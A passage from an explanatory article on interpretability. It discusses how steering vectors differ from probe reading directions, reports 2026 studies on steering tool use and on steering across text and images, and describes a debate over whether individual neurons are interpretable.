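Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise that the shift was only 47–73% as large as the distance between steering with v and steering with a random vector of equal length. This baseline is misleading because the two steering vectors in the first comparison differ by a vector as long as v, while those in the second differ by v minus a nearly perpendicular vector, which is about √2 times as long. We would therefore expect a ratio of about 1/√2 = 0.71 even if the model responded equally to every direction. The ratios in Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. Those in Llama were lower because v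 moved the scores 1.2 to 1.9 times as far as the perpendicular vector did, which suggests that the direction of v mattered.

### What remains of the objection

Steering results alone cannot identify a unique vector if some directions have no effect on later layers. This follows mathematically, even though the experiments don't show that the vectors are interchangeable.

A mean difference, however, is computed from activations rather than from steering results. If the average negative activation is (0, 0) and the average positive one is (1, 5), their difference is (1, 5), even if later layers use only the first number. In that case, steering with (1, 0) would have the same effect on the output, but (1, 0) would wrongly describe how the activations differ. Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition of equivalence misses this distinction because it compares only outputs, even when the researcher can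 observe the activations.

We therefore know how the activations change with the concept, at least for the chosen pairs, but not which part of the change the model uses. In the example, we could find out by steering with (1, 0) and (0, 5) separately, since only the first would have an effect.

A high cosine between steering vectors may reflect something that the model stores but does not use. Suppose later layers read only the first two of the three numbers in an activation, and two concepts have the mean differences (1, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5). Their cosine is 25/26 ≈ 0.96, although the parts that affect the output are perpendicular.

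### Reading and writing a feature

Even when later layers use a concept, its steering and reading directions can differ, as they did in the earlier example with gender and language. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a precise account. Call the vector that a feature adds to the activation its writing vector a. If the features of a text have values z₁, z₂ and so on, the activation is

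h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …

To recover z₁, a reading vector b₁ must have a dot product of about 1 with a₁ and about 0 with every other writing vector. This doesn't require b₁ to resemble a₁, or the writing vectors of different features to be perpendicular.

The proof builds a case where they differ greatly. Here is a version with four numbers and two features, "about cats" and "happy":

| Feature | Writing vector | Reading vector |
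|---|---|---|
| About cats | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Happy | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

A text with the value 1 for cats and 0.5 for happiness has the activation (1, 0.5, 4.5, 0). Its dot products with the reading vectors are 1 and 0.5, so both readings are exact. But the reading and writing vectors for cats have a cosine of only 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees. The two writing vectors have a cosine of 0.9, even though the features vary freely.

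Adding the writing vector for cats raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happiness reading unchanged. Adding the reading vector raises the cat reading by 10 and the happiness reading by 9. Steering with a perfect probe for cats would therefore make the text happier by almost as much as it made the text more about cats.

A large angle between a and b requires long vectors. Since a · b must be close to 1, the cosine of the angle is about 1 divided by the product of their lengths. In the example, both have length √10, so the cosine is 0.1. If no vector is longer than γ and every reading is within ε of the correct value, the cosine is at least (1 − ε)/γ². With γ = 1.1 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.79, so the angle is at most 38 degrees. As γ approaches 1 and ε approaches 0, the two directions become the same and different features become perpendicular.

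The theorem establishes what is possible, but the lengths in trained models have to be measured. Lengths, like angles, also depend on the coordinates. Still, the result settles one dispute about sparse autoencoders, which is whether the encoder or decoder weights contain the "true" features. The encoder weights detect features and the decoder weights use them to rebuild the activation, so the two sets can differ without either being wrong.

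### When the best reader is a poor control

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) show such a gap in a real model in *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*. They had models put a heading, such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search", above each step of an answer, and recorded the activation at the marker that opens a heading, just before its name. Subtracting the average activation before "Code" from the average before "Reasoning" gave a vector for using the code tool less. They computed similar vectors for web searches and for asking the user a question.

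Adding these vectors reduced tool use in 14 of 15 combinations of five models and three kinds of task. On mathematics, Mistral-7B's average number of calls fell from 3.90 to 0.56, and its accuracy fell from 13.3% to 11.8%. Accuracy fell more on questions that needed current information. Llama-3.1-8B made only a quarter fewer calls on them, but its accuracy fell from 56% to 45%.

Chen and colleagues compared five directions, scaled to the same length, on 200 mathematics questions using Llama-3.1-70B. They measured each direction's reading accuracy as the probability that it correctly ranks two activations, one from before each heading, so guessing would give 0.5.

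| Direction | Reading accuracy | Tool calls per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.945 | 0.235 | 69.5% |
| Linear probe | 1.000 | 1.235 | 69.5% |
| Mean difference, each number rescaled by its variance | 0.961 | 0.405 | 69.0% |
| Random | 0.614 | 1.680 | 74.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.631 | 1.755 | 73.5% |

The probe decoded the heading perfectly, but steering with its vector reduced tool calls by only 0.445 relative to the random vector, compared with 1.445 for the mean difference. The comparison had no unsteered run, so we can't tell whether the random vector also reduced tool use.

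Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because tools exist only in the prompt and have no fixed representation in the weights. But the distinction between reading and writing allows for a gap with any concept. To show that tools are special, they would need to run the same comparison on a concept such as sentiment, which they did not do.

They also report that in the 70-billion-parameter model, activations before tool headings were nearly perpendicular to the steering vector, and they treat this as a sign of irregular geometry. A small cosine with a whole activation is weak evidence of that, because a large component shared by the activations can make the cosine small even when the direction separates them perfectly. For example, the activations (10, 0.5) and (10, −0.5) differ only along (0, 1), but their cosines with it are about 0.05 and −0.05. In the experiment, the mean difference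 also separated the headings well.

### Stronger evidence

Researchers can compute a vector in several ways and compare the results. If word pairs, edited sentences and opposed system prompts all give similar gender vectors, the common direction probably doesn't come from the wording of any one set. But the sets need to have different flaws. If the positive texts were longer in every set, for example, that would also make the vectors agree. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect. In the model that reads only the first number, (1, 5) and (1, −5) have the same effect despite a cosine of −0.92. Multiplying each vector by J before comparing them would show that their effects match.

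Another test is to remove each activation's existing component along the vector. This deletes only what was already there, whereas adding a long vector can take an activation far from any that the model normally produces. Chen and colleagues removed the component along their steering vector, which points away from tool use. Tool calls rose in all 15 cases, as expected if the model uses that component to decide whether to call a tool. But accuracy fell in every mathematics and current-information case, so some of the extra calls may have come from general disruption. A fair control would remove an equally large component in an unrelated direction. A random direction wouldn't be adequate, because an activation's component along one is typically very small.

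The effect should also be specific to the concept, which the controls and off-target measurements described earlier can test.

Finally, the vector should work on text unlike the text it was computed from. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B's code-tool vector on a version of the task where the model named its next action in JSON, with no heading. Steering with the vector still removed 64% of tool calls and barely changed accuracy. With Markdown headings that avoided the word "Code", it removed between 56% and 92%, so it did more than suppress that word. But a vector computed from JSON answers removed only 16% of calls when the model used headings, so neither vector was independent of the format.

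Transfer between languages is a harder test. A gender vector computed from English sentences should also change the gender of a person in a French text, which a vector that captured only spelling or English grammar could not do. In the three-number model, for example, the difference between "king" and "queen" turned "roi" into "reine".

### From text to images and back

Images differ from text even more than French does from English. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested three models that produce words and images with the same weights, as one sequence of tokens. The models are Liquid (7 billion parameters), UniAR (8 billion) and Emu3.5 (34 billion).

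For each of eight concepts, they made 100 text pairs, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 image pairs by editing the same picture in opposite directions. They computed a mean difference from each set, using the last token of each text or the average over all tokens of each image. They scaled each difference to length 1 and added it over a range of layers while the model generated text or images.

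A language model compared each steered output with the unsteered one, and the researchers scored each vector by averaging the results over a range of steering strengths. Recovery is a transferred vector's score divided by the score of a vector from the same medium as the output. A recovery of 1 means the two vectors scored the same.

| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
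| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Depth | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Chaos | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Most vectors worked in both directions. This rules out explanations specific to one medium, such as sentence length or the choice of token.

A high recovery can also mean that the vector used for comparison was weak. In Emu3.5, image vectors scored only 0.44 on images at the middle layers, so the text vectors' average recovery of 1.10 corresponds to a score of roughly 0.48. UniAR had a lower recovery of 0.84, but its image vectors scored 0.83, so its text vectors reached about 0.70. Transferred vectors generally needed greater strengths, and the researchers chose a separate range for each setting.

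The cosines between text and image vectors partly match these results. In UniAR's middle layers, they were between 0.14 and 0.60 for five of the eight concepts, and around zero for the rest. Random directions would give values within about 0.03 of zero. Across all three models, vectors with higher cosines tended to transfer better, but the rank correlation was only 0.38. In Emu3.5, the cosines were close to zero for every concept except colour, yet text vectors still steered images. A small shared component may be enough to steer images at high strength, or most of each vector may lie in directions that have little effect.

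The vectors can agree even though text and images occupy separate regions of the activation space. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image lay over ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image. For example, suppose happy and sad sentences lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and happy and sad images at (20, 1) and (20, −1). The images are far from the sentences, but subtracting sad from happy gives (0, 2) in both cases, because subtraction removes whatever the two values share.

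Zeng and colleagues also tried concepts that seem to belong to one medium. A vector for formal language, computed from sentences such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go", made the people in UniAR's images dress more formally. A vector for low image resolution made UniAR's text shorter and less certain. The English-to-French vector added mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters to images, turned the writing in them into French-looking non-words, and made people look more feminine.

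These examples were inspected without a statistical test, but they suggest that the English-to-French vector contains more than a choice of language. The pairs were translations, so their subject matter is unlikely to explain the roofs. The model presumably associates the French language with France, and the vector includes that association. A vector can be close to the model's own representation of a concept and still have side effects, because the model's concept may be broader than the researcher's.

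### Neurons as an alternative

All of this assumes that directions are the right units for describing a model, but some researchers now argue for neurons instead. After gathering information from earlier tokens, each layer of a transformer uses the current activation to compute a number, called the activity, for each of its several thousand neurons. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the activation, scaled by its activity. A neuron therefore has a reading vector, in its input weights, and a writing vector, in its output weights.

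*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and uses neurons to trace how a model reaches its output. Many researchers had for years thought individual neurons were too muddled to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several apparently unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders were meant to find cleaner units.

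In his October 2026 essay "Neural Networks are Already Clean", Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The poles appear to be the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity. These figures come from passages of the essay quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi.

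His best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V-shaped outlines. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face. Cammarata thinks most mixed neurons start by detecting one thing and then come to detect related things. For example, one language neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

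An OpenAI employee called the essay a possible "major moment in scientific history". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture", and thought it defined a single meaning too loosely. He also worries that an explanation may cover only part of what a neuron does.

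In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2-XL. He now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a sample of 500. As thezvi points out, the 1.7% figure is not directly comparable to the 90% reported for the newer model. Better tools, different models and a more generous standard could all raise the number. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and a technical paper is still to come.

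If neurons do turn out to be interpretable, steering vectors will not become meaningless, because the two descriptions are connected. The neurons of one layer contribute

Σ Δnᵢwᵢ

to the mean difference, where Δnᵢ is the change in neuron i's average activity between the two sets of texts and wᵢ is its writing vector. A researcher could list the largest terms for a formality vector and see whether they come from neurons for polite phrases, long words or business letters. Neurons also have an advantage over directions found in activations. The model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so we can't freely mix neurons by changing coordinates, as we can with the numbers in an activation.

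A label such as "detects polite phrases" describes only when a neuron is active. As with a probe, we would have to change the neuron's activity and observe the output to learn what the neuron does.
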